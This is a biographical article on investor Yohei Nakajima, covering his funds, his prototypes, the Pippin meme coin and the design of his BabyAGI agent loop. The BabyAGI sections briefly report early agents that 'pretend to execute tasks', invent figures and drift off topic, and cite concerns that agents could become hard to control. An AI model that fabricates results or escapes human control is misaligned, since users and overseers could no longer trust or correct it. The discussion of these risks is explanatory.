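# Yohei Nakajima: venture capitalist and creator of BabyAGI

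## Career from startup accelerators to Untapped Capital

Yohei Nakajima is a venture capitalist in the Seattle area and the co-founder of Untapped Capital, a small firm that invests in very young companies. Outside investing, he is known mostly for BabyAGI, a short open-source program from March 2023 that became one of the best-known early AI agents. He has never worked as an engineer. Before co-founding Untapped Capital, he spent about a decade finding and supporting startups for other organisations.

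A few terms come up throughout his career. A venture capital firm invests other people's money in young companies in return for part ownership. Pre-seed is the earliest round of outside investment in a startup, often before it has much revenue. An accelerator is a fixed-length programme that gives startups mentoring, contacts and usually a small investment. Techstars (2026), which runs many accelerators, announced a class of twelve startups for a 13-week course in Tokyo that August. Outbound sourcing means searching for startups and contacting them instead of waiting for referrals. A large language model, or "model", is an AI system that learns from text and produces text in reply to a prompt. An AI agent is a program that uses a model to choose and carry out a series of steps toward a goal.

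### Los Angeles, Techstars and Scrum Ventures

Nakajima grew up in the Seattle area, according to the technology news site GeekWire, and studied economics, finance and leadership at Claremont McKenna College in California. AI Engineer's *Yohei Nakajima*, a 2026 profile from a conference for AI developers, dates his startup work to 2009, when he began organising founder communities in Los Angeles. He ran events and courses in coworking spaces and coded as a hobby. In a 2025 podcast interview, The Next Next's *From Art to AI*, he said his side projects included a website for Los Angeles tech events.

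In 2014 he joined Techstars as programme manager of an accelerator it was starting with Disney. NFX's *Investing Profile*, an entry in an investor directory, dates that job to 2014 and 2015. The companies were often barely formed. The Walt Disney Company's history of the programme describes one that consisted of three new graduates who had driven from New York to California. Nakajima's biographies say that he "helped" launch the accelerator, which seems consistent with his rank. Dean Takahashi, who covered the launch for GamesBeat, wrote that Michael Abrams, a Disney senior vice president, was in charge. A managing director set up the accelerator for Techstars. According to that person's Wellfound profile, Techstars and Disney backed 20 startups together in the first two years.

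His next job, director of pipeline in 2016 and 2017, led more directly to his own firm. Accelerator staff can choose only among the startups that apply, and if they simply wait for applications, they mostly hear from founders who already know about Techstars or know somebody there. A director of pipeline searches for startups that would suit a programme, writes to founders who have had no contact with it, and persuades some of them to apply. Takahashi's launch report listed eight cities where Techstars ran programmes. By the time Nakajima was recruiting for all of them, there were more than 30, according to The Org's *Yohei Nakajima*, a biography from his Scrum Ventures years. In an interview with Glasp, a web-highlighting startup, Nakajima said he led this outreach to startups that had not yet been through an accelerator. Such companies have little revenue or press coverage to search by,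 so finding them takes a lot of work.

He then moved to Scrum Ventures, a San Francisco Bay Area fund with close ties to Japan. He told The Next Next, correcting himself as he spoke, that he was there from roughly 2016 to 2020. A career directory entry, *Yohei Nakajima*, gives 2018 to 2020, which fits better with his Techstars dates. At Scrum he led the development of Scrum Studio, the arm that designed and ran startup programmes for large companies, including Nintendo, Panasonic and Dentsu. He was also a venture partner on the investment team and joined the board of Misapplied Sciences, a display-technology startup. He told Glasp that he continued his outbound work.

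Most of this history comes from what Nakajima or his employers wrote. The Org's biography and the May 2023 notes to *E114*, an episode of the investing podcast The Desi VC, use the same sentences about Techstars and Scrum. GeekWire independently names both employers. Nakajima describes himself as one of the more experienced people in outbound sourcing at the pre-seed stage. His job history makes that plausible, but no published figure shows how many startups his outreach brought to Techstars or how those startups did.

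### Untapped Capital and under-networked founders

Nakajima founded Untapped Capital in 2020 with Jessica Jackley, a co-founder of the microlending site Kiva. He told Glasp that he got the idea by asking himself what he was unusually good at. Investors in larger, later-stage companies routinely approach founders cold, while pre-seed investors mostly rely on introductions. Because pre-seed investors' networks overlap, a few well-connected founders get much of the attention.

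In its launch pitch, carried in Beyond the Billion's *Untapped Capital*, the firm used this to argue for backing what it called "undernetworked" founders. When many investors reach the same founder through referrals, they bid up the price of the company. A fund that finds an equally good company without that competition gets a larger share for the same money. The firm also claimed that some good founders would get money they might otherwise have missed. It expected about 90% of the companies it considered to come from its own outreach. By July 2022, when socalTECH's *Untapped Capital Raises First Fund* (2022) appeared, the firm was describing the founders it wanted as "young, underrepresented, small town, immigrant".

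Untapped had set out to raise $10 million. socalTECH reported that the first fund had closed but didn't give its size; GeekWire later put it at $9.5 million, with 36 investments. The typical investment has grown. In May 2023, The Desi VC reported investments of $100,000 to $250,000 in companies valued at $3 million to $7 million. In 2025, GeekWire reported an average of $250,000 to $500,000, at valuations of $10 million or lower. That average probably describes the firm's newer investments, because $9.5 million across 36 companies is only about $264,000 each, before the firm takes its fees.

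The entry price matters so much to the argument because it determines how large a stake a fund's money buys. A fund that invests $250,000 at a post-money valuation (the value of the whole company including the new investment) of $10 million gets a 2.5% stake. At a $5 million valuation, the same money buys 5%. Both stakes shrink as the company issues new shares to later investors. If the company sells 20% of itself in each of three later rounds, an early investor who adds no more money keeps 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2%, of the original stake.

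| | Entry at $10 million | Entry at $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Stake at the start | 2.5% | 5% |
| Stake after three later rounds | 1.28% | 2.56% |
| Share of a $100 million sale | $1.28 million | $2.56 million |
| Sale price at which the stake is worth $9.5 million | about $742 million | about $371 million |

The last row shows the sale price at which a single investment would pay back the whole first fund. Halving the entry price halves the sale price needed.

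But this holds only if the two companies have the same prospects, an assumption made in the launch pitch with the phrase "similarly great companies". A low price can be a bargain that other investors overlooked or a fair discount. Founders with few contacts may struggle to hire or to raise their next round, and a startup that runs out of money returns nothing, whatever the entry price. Nakajima remarked that later-stage investors do more outbound searching, which makes the next round somewhat less of a concern, but a pre-seed company usually has to get through a seed round first.

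Settling the matter would require Untapped's records. The firm could compare companies it found without a referral with referred companies from the same stage and years, looking at what it paid, how many raised another round, and eventually how much cash came back. It would have to decide which founders counted as under-networked before anyone knew how they had done, or it would tend to apply the label to those who succeeded. A comparison with other firms should use the fund's return after fees against the returns of funds that began investing at about the same time.

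None of these figures appears in Untapped's public statements or in press coverage of the firm, and no returns for its funds are public. Regulatory filings don't provide them either. According to AngelList, a platform that hosts investment funds, most US venture firms file only a shortened version of Form ADV, the government's disclosure form for investment advisers. Even the full form deals with matters such as fees, assets and disciplinary history. It is also early to judge the funds' performance, because the first fund closed in 2022 and pre-seed companies often take many years to sell or go public.

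The firm's method has since changed, which would complicate any test. Nakajima told Glasp that outbound sourcing is now one tactic within a "top-down" approach. He picks an industry, narrows it to a niche, forms a view of where it is heading and then looks for startups that would do well if he is right. Building prototypes in public helps him form that view. Since BabyAGI, many founders have come to him, so a good result from a recent investment might be due more to his fame than to cold outreach. In September 2025 he announced a second Untapped fund, which AI Engineer reports he tied to building in public, proactive sourcing and spotting technical shifts early.

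### Agent Fund

Nakajima had by then started a separate fund for companies that build or use AI agents. According to a 27 January press release from Agent Fund (2025), hundreds of founders had approached him for investment after BabyAGI. (The release dates BabyAGI to April 2022, nearly a year too early.) His partners are Adam Silverman and Alex Reibman, co-founders of a company that makes tools for testing and monitoring agents. Untapped handles the fund's operations, and had already backed agent startups such as E2B and Cognosys.

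Agent Fund is a rolling fund on AngelList, so investors subscribe by the quarter instead of committing a single sum at the start. In *Agent Fund*, Nakajima, Silverman and Reibman set a minimum subscription of $10,000 a quarter for four quarters. The managers take a fee of 2% a year and 20% of profits. They aimed to raise between $2 million and $10 million and planned to put $50,000 to $200,000 into each startup. With $2 million, the fund would have $500,000 a quarter to invest, which they expected to spread over two or three startups a month.

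In practice the investments seem to have been smaller. Nakajima told The Next Next later in 2025 that the fund was writing checks of $25,000 to $50,000. That would fit a fund near or below the bottom of its target, but the partners may have chosen to spread the money across more companies. He also said that Agent Fund is much less sensitive to valuation than Untapped, whereas a low entry price was half the argument for the first fund. He explained that the aim is partly to learn, because small stakes in companies that sell agents, make tools for them or run on them internally help him see which kind of business makes money.

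The launch material calls the fund "semi-autonomous". AI would help find companies, research them and manage the portfolio, while people would still make the key decisions. When the host of The Next Next asked whether agents were allocating the capital, Nakajima said no, but added that the partners were moving in that direction and saw the fund as a place to experiment with it.

### Roles as of late 2026

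Nakajima is co-founder and managing partner of Untapped Capital and one of the three general partners of Agent Fund. Older biographies call him a general partner of Untapped, and so does *Untapped Capital*, an AI Engineer profile of the firm last checked in August 2026. The two titles are compatible because general partners run a venture fund and a managing partner is usually the senior one among them. Jackley still leads Untapped with him.

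Investing remains his main occupation. He told The Next Next that he considers it his life's work, and told Glasp that he invests rather than founding a startup because investors get to spend the working day with founders, while founders are too busy to. Untapped was still making new investments in September 2026, when it helped fund a $2.1 million pre-seed round for a startup called Monid, according to F4 Fund's *Untapped Capital*, an investor directory entry from October. He also continues to write software, most recently ActiveGraph, a system for building agents that keep a permanent record of their own actions.

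## Building prototypes in public as a way to invest

Building in public means sharing unfinished work and what the maker learned from it. Nakajima does this with small pieces of software, often made in an evening or a weekend. He posts them on X and releases many of them as open-source code. He told Glasp that he had made more than 100.

The habit grew out of his work at Untapped, which he started in 2020. He wanted a custom CRM, a database for tracking founders, companies and conversations. He began coding it himself but soon decided that this was a poor use of a fund manager's time, he said in late 2023 on The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public*. He switched to no-code tools, which let people assemble software from ready-made parts. The pandemic had begun, he was working alone at home, and for the first time he had no employer to stop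 him from talking about what he made, so he tweeted about it. Founders of no-code startups got in touch, and other investors, who now saw him as "the no code guy", sent him similar companies.

He doesn't start companies himself. After BabyAGI became popular, he asked a few investors and startup studios about turning it into a business, but he didn't want to run one while managing a fund. He also doesn't maintain his releases as open-source products, which would mean reviewing outsiders' changes and keeping a stable version. He accepted two contributions to BabyAGI, then decided he shouldn't spend his time on reviews, partly because he didn't understand the code people were sending. He guessed that he still used 20 to 30% of his first 70 or so projects and had retired more than half.

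The practice is harder to separate from marketing. Nakajima posts rough prototypes partly to find out what a new technology can do, whereas ordinary marketing presents a finished product to potential buyers. But he also told Glasp that one of his goals is content marketing for the firm, and that some of his projects would make poor startups but are good ideas for going viral. He described the practice to GeekWire as "R&D and marketing and relationship-building all tied into one".

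### From prototype to investment

Nakajima usually starts with a new technology he wants to try, often an API (a service that lets one program use another). He said in 2023 that he typically posted a result within 12 hours of wondering whether a model could do something. Developers using the same technology and founders building on it reply to his posts. He uses those conversations, and the problems he had with the prototype, to judge which products might work. For example, he came to think that a startup would find it easier to sell a specialised agent, made for one type of customer, than a general one. He then looks for companies that fit his view. The notes to *The Automated VC*, a 2025 episode of the software company Carta's podcast The Data Minute, describe the same process, in which he uses X and the BabyAGI community to follow trends and meet founders.

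By his account, this has happened with no-code tools, then with Web3 (software built on blockchains), and then with AI. He admitted to The Cognitive Revolution that the hours saved through automation would not justify the hours he spent building. He gained enjoyment, learning and deal flow (a supply of companies he might invest in).

More deal flow doesn't necessarily lead to better investments. A weekend prototype can show that software is possible, but not that anybody will pay for it. Nakajima seems well aware of this, since he told Glasp that he takes notice when founders have talked to 300 potential customers before deciding what to build. Meeting founders through his posts also conflicts somewhat with Untapped's original plan to find founders with few contacts, because people who reply to an investor's posts about AI are already in that investor's circle. But replying to a post requires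 no introduction, so a founder in a small town can do it as easily as one in San Francisco. Which of these matters more depends on who has written to him.

### From a search engine to a startup database

One project slightly predates the pandemic beginnings Nakajima describes. AskAnything.vc, a search engine that covered only writing by venture capitalists, launched on 5 February 2020, according to its page on Product Hunt, a site where people announce new software (*AskAnything.vc*, 2020). In his launch comment on that page, Nakajima explained that he often answered founders' questions by sending them articles and wanted an easier way to find them. He raised the idea on a Thursday with the founder of a startup called Jingle, whom he had never spoken to before, and they built it that weekend.

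Untapped's no-code operating system took much longer to build and kept growing. It was built around Airtable, an online database. When Nakajima saved a startup's website in Pocket, a bookmarking app, an automation added the company to Airtable and pulled a description from its site. At his peak he ran 20,000 automated tasks a month through Zapier, which passes data between apps. The firm also used no-code tools to build its website and its portal for fund investors.

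In 2021 he turned to NFTs, blockchain records of who owns a digital item. His Tango NFT, released that September, gave the owners of each NFT collection a private message board. PixelBeasts was his own collection of 10,000 pictures, each 24 by 24 pixels. According to Harvest.art's *PixelBeasts (Beastopia)*, buyers also got access to events, games and a community of investors, founders and developers. PixelBeasts brought him Web3 deals, but running it alongside the fund was too much work, and he gave this as one reason for not making BabyAGI into a company.

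Nakajima made Geppetto to speed up his own prototyping. It dates to October 2022, according to his Product Hunt profile, the month before ChatGPT came out. Geppetto let people who couldn't code save prompts for GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, run several at once and share the results as simple tools. Before long he was asking ChatGPT to write code and pasting it into Replit, an online programming service. Later he let Replit's agent do the whole job. He told Glasp that he doesn't really look at the code at all when he uses the agent.

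He made two of his better-known recent projects this way, both released in May 2025. VCpedia collects posts on X about startup funding, uses AI to pick out the companies and investors and remove duplicates, and sends a daily newsletter. He built it to try X's API. He started Keepyard after Pocket announced that it was closing, challenging himself to make an open-source replacement within 24 hours. The result had a browser extension and some AI features, though he later conceded that it didn't work as well as Pocket.

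### AI inside Untapped

Many of the prototypes are for the firm's own use. GeekWire reported in 2025 that Nakajima and his colleagues used AI to find and assess deals, enter data and do marketing. Founders can test pitches and ideas on a chatbot named Mean VC. Another, VC Associate, lets them practise a pitch and download an investment memo, according to AI Engineer. Nakajima has also built an AI version of himself to advise founders. He said his tools for researching companies and writing memos came from about 15 projects, each built on earlier ones, the earliest of which were slow no-code versions.

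Nakajima told The Cognitive Revolution that he used an agent to prepare for calls with large companies that wanted advice about AI. He would ask it to list a company's business units and suggest three uses of language models for each. For a company with seven units, it produced 21 ideas, which he could skim in 30 seconds to pick the few worth mentioning. He didn't need the list to be complete, because without the agent he would have had no time to prepare. He likewise advises businesses to start by using AI for work they wish they were doing, because at first it will probably do their existing work worse than their staff do.

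Nakajima doesn't really use AI to score startups. He speaks to about one in 100 companies he comes across, and doubts he could build a system that would choose the same one. Venture funds depend on a few extreme successes, which he thinks are especially hard for AI to spot. Still, he told Glasp that a largely automated venture fund could exist within five years as an experiment, and that he would like to be the one to build it.

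### Wokelo

The clearest published example of building that led to an investment is Wokelo, a Seattle startup. Untapped was making AI tools for due diligence, the research investors do on a company before putting money in, and Nakajima mentioned one in his comment launching Geppetto. GeekWire reported that Untapped was introduced to Wokelo, which was developing a similar product, and invested in its pre-seed round in 2023. TeaserClub's deal database entry, *Untapped Capital*, also lists the investment and gives Wokelo's customers as private equity funds, investment banks and consulting firms.

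Untapped had worked on the same problem, so it could presumably judge Wokelo's product better than an investor who had only seen a demonstration. That supports the "R&D" part of Nakajima's description. The case for doing the work in public is weaker, because GeekWire did not report who made the introduction or whether that person had learned of Untapped's tools from Nakajima's posts. If a mutual contact already knew that both firms were working on due diligence, building the tools led to the introduction without any help from the publicity. The two firms are also in the same metropolitan area, so they might have met anyway.

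Other possible cases are less well documented. Nakajima has built projects on the software of VideoDB, a company in Untapped's portfolio, and says that using young startups' APIs is a fun way to build relationships with their founders. But he didn't tell Glasp whether he was using VideoDB before Untapped invested. If the investment came first, the prototypes were a way to help a company he already had a stake in. The agent startups E2B and Cognosys may have come to Untapped through BabyAGI, but it isn't clear how those deals began. Wokelo shows that building can lead to an investment, but one company is far too little evidence to tell how often that happens.

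### Audience and talks

Nakajima posts mainly on X, where he gained many of his followers through BabyAGI. He reads X as much as he posts, bookmarking new projects and reviewing the bookmarks before quarterly sessions on AI trends with his fund's investors. He told Glasp that BabyAGI had also helped him raise money, and that many of the people he meets are introduced by someone who knows him because of it. He keeps a log of his projects at yohei.me. Good First Issue's *yoheinakajima repositories*, an index of open-source code, lists 91 repositories under his name and shows that the log last changed on 13 August 2026.

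He is a frequent podcast guest. On Every's *Building AI That Builds Itself* (2024), he and the host used one of his coding agents to make a Snake game during the recording. The episode notes describe him as an investor by day and an AI tinkerer by night, and Frameless Podcast's *What AI is Missing Today* quotes the line "VC by day, builder by night." Nakajima had introduced himself in almost those words when he launched Geppetto, so the press has partly adopted his own description.

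In 2023 he spoke at TED AI in San Francisco, alongside Andrew Ng, Stephen Wolfram and others. Soon afterwards he told The Cognitive Revolution that the talk was a memorised monologue of about nine minutes on identity. It began with how making BabyAGI had led him to self-reflection, as he watched the program work and asked himself what he would have done differently. It ended with the hope that AI could help people understand one another. In 2026 he presented ActiveGraph at a conference for AI developers, according to AI Engineer's *Active Graph Agent Runtime (BabyAGI 4)* (2026).

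### Pippin

The worst likely outcome of most of Nakajima's prototypes is that he wastes a weekend, but strangers put money into Pippin. It started with a picture of a unicorn that OpenAI's o1-mini model drew and he posted on X. Somebody asked its name, so he showed the picture to ChatGPT, which suggested Pippin, and he posted the answer. In *Pippin*, the introduction to the project's code on GitHub, Nakajima wrote that this led to a meme coin being created without his knowledge.

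A meme coin is a cryptocurrency based on a joke or an image, usually with no business behind it. AI-themed ones were popular at the time. In December 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that Fartcoin, an idea generated by a chatbot, had reached a total value of $1 billion. OKX's *PIPPIN Launch*, a promotional article from a crypto exchange, dates both the unicorn post and the Pippin coin to 9 November 2024.

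Nakajima chose to treat the coin as an opportunity to turn Pippin into a "family-friendly AI influencer", and explained that AI influencers interested him as an investor. He wrote a program that repeatedly selects an activity for Pippin, such as napping, drawing, taking a walk or posting on X. It rules out activities that Pippin has done too often, gives each of the others a probability, and picks one at random. The probabilities depend on scores for energy and happiness, so low energy makes a nap more likely. After each activity, the program stores the result as a memory and adjusts the scores. Nakajima published the code and invited people to add activities.

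His introduction to the code doesn't say whether he owned any of the coin. According to the OKX article, he set up his first wallet on Solana, the coin's blockchain, and acquired tokens. But the article gives no amount or evidence, and the exchange acknowledges using AI to help write it, so it can't establish what he held. Whether he held the coin matters because his involvement may have moved the price. *pippin Shrouded in Dark Clouds*, a post that another exchange, Gate, republished in December 2025, claims that the coin's value rose to $330 million after he endorsed it and then fell by 90%. The post is anonymous and hostile, but CryptoSlate's *50 secret wallets fueled PIPPIN’s 556% rally* also associates the early peak with his endorsement.

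CryptoSlate was writing about a second surge, in late 2025. The blockchain analysis firm Bubblemaps had found 50 connected wallets that bought $19 million worth of the coin. None had any earlier activity, and all had received their money from the same exchange at around the same times. Another 26 addresses had withdrawn 44% of the total supply from Gate over two months. When a few owners hold most of a coin, little is left for everyone else to trade, so modest purchases can push the price up sharply and the large holders can sell to latecomers. Bubblemaps later put the share in "insider" wallets at about 80%, Jin reports in *'Up 1680% this month' PIPPIN embroiled in centralization controversy*. CryptoSlate did not connect Nakajima with any of the wallets, and reported that he had posted nothing new about the project that would explain the rise.

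The coin was worth around $870 million in February 2026, according to The Defiant's *PIPPIN Jumps 23% as AI and Meme Tokens Gain Momentum*. FXEmpire's *pippin (PIPPIN) Profile & Statistics* listed its value at about $26 million on 11 May. Anyone who bought at the February price and held until then had lost about 97% of their money.

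## BabyAGI: how it worked and how it was received

BabyAGI began as another of Nakajima's quick experiments, about number 70 by his count. In March 2023 people on Twitter were using ChatGPT as a startup co-founder, a trend known as HustleGPT. The name HustleGPT came from a prompt one user gave GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, on 15 March. Fortune (2023) reported that the user told the model it was "an entrepreneurial AI" with $100, which it had to turn into as much money as possible without doing anything illegal. He would carry out its instructions, except for manual labour. Following those instructions, he bought a cheap domain name and set up an affiliate marketing site about eco-friendly products.

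Nakajima wanted to join in but didn't have time. In a spring 2023 interview, Arize AI's *What Is BabyAGI?*, he said this made him wonder whether he could build an AI founder that would do it all without him. He gave a slightly different account in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, saying he had set out to automate some of his research as an investor. According to the second account, he based the method on his own to-do list. He starts each morning with the first item, adds tasks through the day, and reviews and reorders them at night.

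He posted a demonstration on Twitter in late March. A friend he identified only as Jenny asked in reply whether he had just built a "Baby AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Jenny was half joking, and Nakajima later wrote in the notes to his code that he did not mean to imply the program was AGI. Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima realised only after her reply that the program would work better as a general agent for completing tasks than as a startup founder.

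The demonstration was popular, and Nakajima decided he needed a research paper to go with it. He gave his code to GPT-4, which wrote *Task-driven Autonomous Agent Utilizing GPT-4, Pinecone, and LangChain for Diverse Applications*. He shared the article on 28 March. Like an academic paper, it has an abstract, flow charts and a section on risks, but it only describes the design and reports no experiments.

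The public code came a few days later. The software index ecosyste.ms dates the repository to 00:40 UTC on 3 April, which was still 2 April in Seattle. Nakajima had cut the program to 140 lines (105 of code, 22 blank and 13 of comments), according to his notes in an early copy of *babyagi*. The prototype had used LangChain, a toolkit for connecting models to other software, and he had also got it working with Zapier. He told Arize AI that the prototype could search the web and add to files. He removed all of this from the public version because he wanted to introduce a basic design others could build on.

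### The loop

The user gives BabyAGI an objective and a first task. The program then repeats six steps:

1. It takes the first task off the list.
2. It searches a database for related earlier work.
3. It sends the model the objective, the task and whatever the search found, and the model writes an answer.
4. It stores the answer in the database.
5. It sends the model the objective, the finished task, the answer and the tasks still waiting, and asks for new tasks that don't overlap with them.
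6. It asks the model to put the whole list in order of priority.

Steps 3, 5 and 6 each call the model. Nakajima called them the execution agent, the task creation agent and the prioritisation agent, though each is a short function with its own prompt. He told Fast Company Middle East to imagine two copies of ChatGPT talking to each other, one as the task manager and the other as the "task doer".

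Nakajima at first meant the last step only to remove duplicates, because he had noticed the program creating the same tasks again. Since the model was going through the whole list anyway, he asked it to reorder the tasks too. His interviewer at Arize AI found this the most novel part of the design, because developers usually had to specify an agent's steps and their order. The program still repeated tasks, a problem Nakajima said was "absolutely not solved".

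The database was Pinecone, a vector database, which finds text by its meaning. A separate model first turns each piece of text into an embedding, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, so the program can find related entries by comparing their embeddings. A common way to compare two embeddings, *a* and *b*, is to calculate the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

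The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom corrects for their lengths. A result near 1 means the texts are closely related. A search for "shop rents" can therefore find an entry about "lease costs", although the phrases share no words. In *What is BabyAGI?*, an explainer for IBM, Belcic and Stryker describe the database as the program's memory. BabyAGI needs this memory because the model keeps nothing between calls.

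LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide*, which shows how to rebuild the program with LangChain's tools, includes code that looks up the five closest entries in this memory but gives the model only the names of their tasks. The names may show that an earlier task dealt with rents, but not what the rents were. In that version, findings reach later tasks mainly through step 5, where the model receives the latest answer and can put details from it into the new tasks.

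### An example, and why the loop may never finish

Suppose somebody asks BabyAGI to choose a neighbourhood in Tacoma for a bakery, and the first task is to list what matters. The model lists rent, foot traffic and nearby competitors as the most important factors. The program stores this answer, and the model generates three new tasks to compare rents, estimate foot traffic and list existing bakeries. It ranks the rent comparison first, so the second pass begins there. After writing an answer about rents, the model might generate further tasks to check parking, licences and building costs.

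If each pass takes one task off the list and adds three, and the last step removes none as duplicates, the list grows by two tasks per pass. After *n* passes, the program has made 3*n* model calls, not counting those that create embeddings, and has 1 + 2*n* tasks waiting. Ten passes use 30 calls and leave 21 tasks.

| Passes | Model calls | Tasks waiting | Tasks sent for reordering, in total |
|---|---|---|---|
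| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 30 | 21 | 120 |
| 100 | 300 | 201 | 10,200 |

The last column matters because OpenAI charges by the amount of text. The program sends the model the whole list for each reordering, so these calls become more expensive as the list grows. In this example, running ten times as many passes means sending 85 times as many task descriptions for reordering.

The list gets shorter only if the model adds fewer than one task per pass on average, and the program prompts it for more tasks after every answer. No step checks whether the objective has been met, so if the model chose a neighbourhood in the fifth pass, the program would still go on to a sixth. A user who left it running for eight hours, with each call taking ten seconds, would be billed for 2,880 calls.

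Nakajima knew about this problem and warned in his notes to the code that running the script continuously could result in high usage charges. The GPT-4 article also listed the risk of creating tasks faster than the system could complete them. A simple remedy is to set a limit, as in the version in LangChain's *BabyAGI* guide for JavaScript programmers, which stops when the task list is empty or after a maximum number of passes. The limit controls the cost, but the user still has to judge whether the work is finished.

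### What it could not do

The public version could only write text. If asked to compare rents in Tacoma, it couldn't look at any listings, so the model would answer from its training data and might make up figures. It could write an email to a landlord but not send it. LangChain's user guide says that BabyAGI can "pretend to execute tasks". LangChain's JavaScript guide warns that without extra tools, the program makes a list of tasks but gives no concrete results when it tries to carry them out.

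Kahn also reported that Nakajima's original version "didn't actually execute its responses". This is true of the code he released, but Nakajima said his private prototype could search the web. Other developers soon added such tools back. Nakajima thought LangChain had based its version on code he shared with "Harrison" (presumably Harrison Chase, its co-founder). Some people let the program write and run its own code.

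Tools didn't make these early agents reliable. Sully Omar, a Vancouver developer, told Fast Company Middle East that he had asked his own agent to research the market for waterproof shoes, but it started researching shoelaces. He said that agents got confused and couldn't tell when they were in a loop. BabyAGI had the same weakness because the model that went off topic also chose the next task.

Within weeks of BabyAGI's release, Nakajima told Arize AI that people were already disappointed that it couldn't do everything for them, and said it was never supposed to. He was blunter in a 2026 conference talk, where he said the original system did not work, according to AI Engineer's written version. The loop did run, and it showed other programmers how a model could plan its own work, but there is little sign that the 105 lines of code could finish a substantial job unaided.

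### Auto-GPT and the claim to be first

Auto-GPT, the other famous agent of that spring, appeared in the same week. Toran Bruce Richards created it. He was the Edinburgh-based founder of Significant Gravitas, a company that applies video game techniques to other kinds of software. He had originally wanted an agent that would email him the day's AI news. According to Kahn, Richards uploaded the code on 30 March.

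Both programs used a model to create tasks and work through them, but Auto-GPT had far more built in, including the ability to search the internet, start new agents to handle subtasks, and write and debug code. People who wanted a working assistant had more reason to try Auto-GPT, while BabyAGI was easier to read and change. Nakajima said that people had wanted "a full-blown solution" and called what Richards built impressive.

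The dates don't support Every's 2024 description of BabyAGI as "the first open-source autonomous AI agent". Nakajima shared the GPT-4 article two days before Richards's upload, but released the code three days after it. He hasn't always encouraged the claim. He told Arize AI that Richards had been working on Auto-GPT before BabyAGI existed, and that "agents aren't new", since LangChain already had them. He thought BabyAGI was interesting because it ran without stopping.

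Nakajima also recalled that Auto-GPT had slowly gained about 40 stars (bookmarks from users who like a project) on GitHub before his article came out, and that the number then rose quickly. If he is right, Auto-GPT's code was public before 28 March, which further weakens the case that BabyAGI came first. His article would also have helped make Auto-GPT famous, but he is the only source for that, and the two projects were attracting attention at almost the same time.

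### Why it spread

Kahn attributed BabyAGI's popularity partly to its simple code and partly to its whimsical name. A programmer could read all 105 lines in a few minutes and see where to add something. Nakajima told Arize AI that many people who hadn't coded for years wrote to say that BabyAGI had got them to start again. He had kept the prompts plain, without worked examples, so that other people could develop the program in their own way.

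By mid-April people were posting videos of BabyAGI looking for sales prospects for a business. Developers made versions that worked on several tasks at once, controlled robots or moved a character around a role-playing game. Nakajima particularly liked God Mode, a web-based tool that suggests tasks and waits for the user to approve them. He was on a ten-day family trip for part of this time and tried to stay off Twitter, but found it impossible.

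| Date | Stars | Forks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 21 April 2023 | 12,000 | not given | Sequoia Capital |
| 12 May 2025 | 21,445 | 2,808 | ecosyste.ms |
| 31 January 2026 or later | 22,285 | not given | Enterprise DNA |

The first figure is from *Agents on the Brain*, an article by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, and the last is from Enterprise DNA's directory of AI tools. More than half of the stars came in the first three weeks. Auto-GPT was growing much faster, and passed 100,000 stars on 21 April 2023. Stars show how many people noticed a project rather than how many used it. The repository has also held a different program since September 2024, so the later stars aren't all for the original.

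A fork is a user's own copy of the code, and many people make one without changing anything, so named derivatives are better evidence of influence. LangChain included a version of BabyAGI in its experimental package, with separate components for creating, prioritising and executing tasks. miurla's *babyagi ui* gave the program a web interface. Academic citations would be another measure, but nobody seems to have published a dated count, and some papers may mention the program without formally citing it.

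On 5 April Nakajima wrote in his notes to *babyagi* that he was torn between expanding the program and keeping it simple. He leaned towards keeping the core simple and using the repository to compare other people's approaches. He also brought in a former head of product at OpenAI to help him consider what BabyAGI might become. He expected the excitement about agents to give way to "a little winter" before useful tools arrived, though he joked that with AI the winter might last three weeks.

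### Cost and control

Critics in 2023 had two concerns. The first was money, because a program that runs in a loop can quickly run up a large bill. Nakajima replied to Kahn that "it's important to understand the costs of services you are using", and said that he communicated the risk clearly. His notes to the code do warn of it clearly. But users who didn't read the notes could miss the warning, and the public version had no spending limit.

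The second was control. Oren Etzioni, an emeritus computer scientist at the University of Washington and the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that language models were quite limited, but that agents based on them were potentially much more powerful. He said it was easy "to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control". He considered accidental charges the most immediate risk, but thought the agents' development deserved careful assessment because it was a step towards systems that could act on their own across the internet. Kahn's own list of dangers included cyberattacks, fraud, automated misinformation and unintended purchases.

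Nakajima's reply in that article dealt only with costs. He addressed control in the Arize AI interview, where he agreed that letting a computer make decisions raised the risk, especially if it could do things like send money. He recommended having a person approve an agent's actions during testing, and removing that step only after gaining enough confidence and setting up monitors to catch errors.

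The GPT-4 article went further than he did, with a section on worst cases that described the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything people need to survive. It suggested adding a "security/safety agent" to check the system's inputs and outputs. The public code had no such agent. An agent that was just another call to the same model might well have missed the mistakes the model was making elsewhere.

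Nakajima was right to focus on costs for the public version on its own, since a program that only writes text can do little direct harm apart from running up a bill. Etzioni was talking about agents in general, and his concern applied to BabyAGI as soon as people connected it to tools, as Nakajima intended when he released it.

### The animal-named versions

Nakajima later made a series of modified versions of BabyAGI, named in alphabetical order after animals, except for one named after an elf. Several are listed in a directory run by E2B, one of the agent startups that Untapped backed.

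- **BabyBeeAGI** used one more complex prompt to manage the tasks. It could analyse and combine information more thoroughly, but E2B notes that it was slower and made occasional errors.
- **BabyCatAGI**, at about 300 lines, created its task list only once. It could search the web, and combined its results into a summary report, according to E2B.
- **BabyDeerAGI** worked on several tasks in parallel and could ask the user for information. AI Agent Store's *Agentic AI Comparison* says that it ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a cheaper model than GPT-4.
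- **BabyElfAGI** made it easier to add new abilities, which Nakajima called skills.
- **BabyFoxAGI** added a chat window, and skills such as making images and researching startups.

BabyCatAGI prevented the runaway list by having the model plan all the tasks at the start. If the model plans ten tasks, the program finishes after ten. But it can't add a task when an answer turns up something unexpected, and the ability to do so was the main attraction of the original loop.

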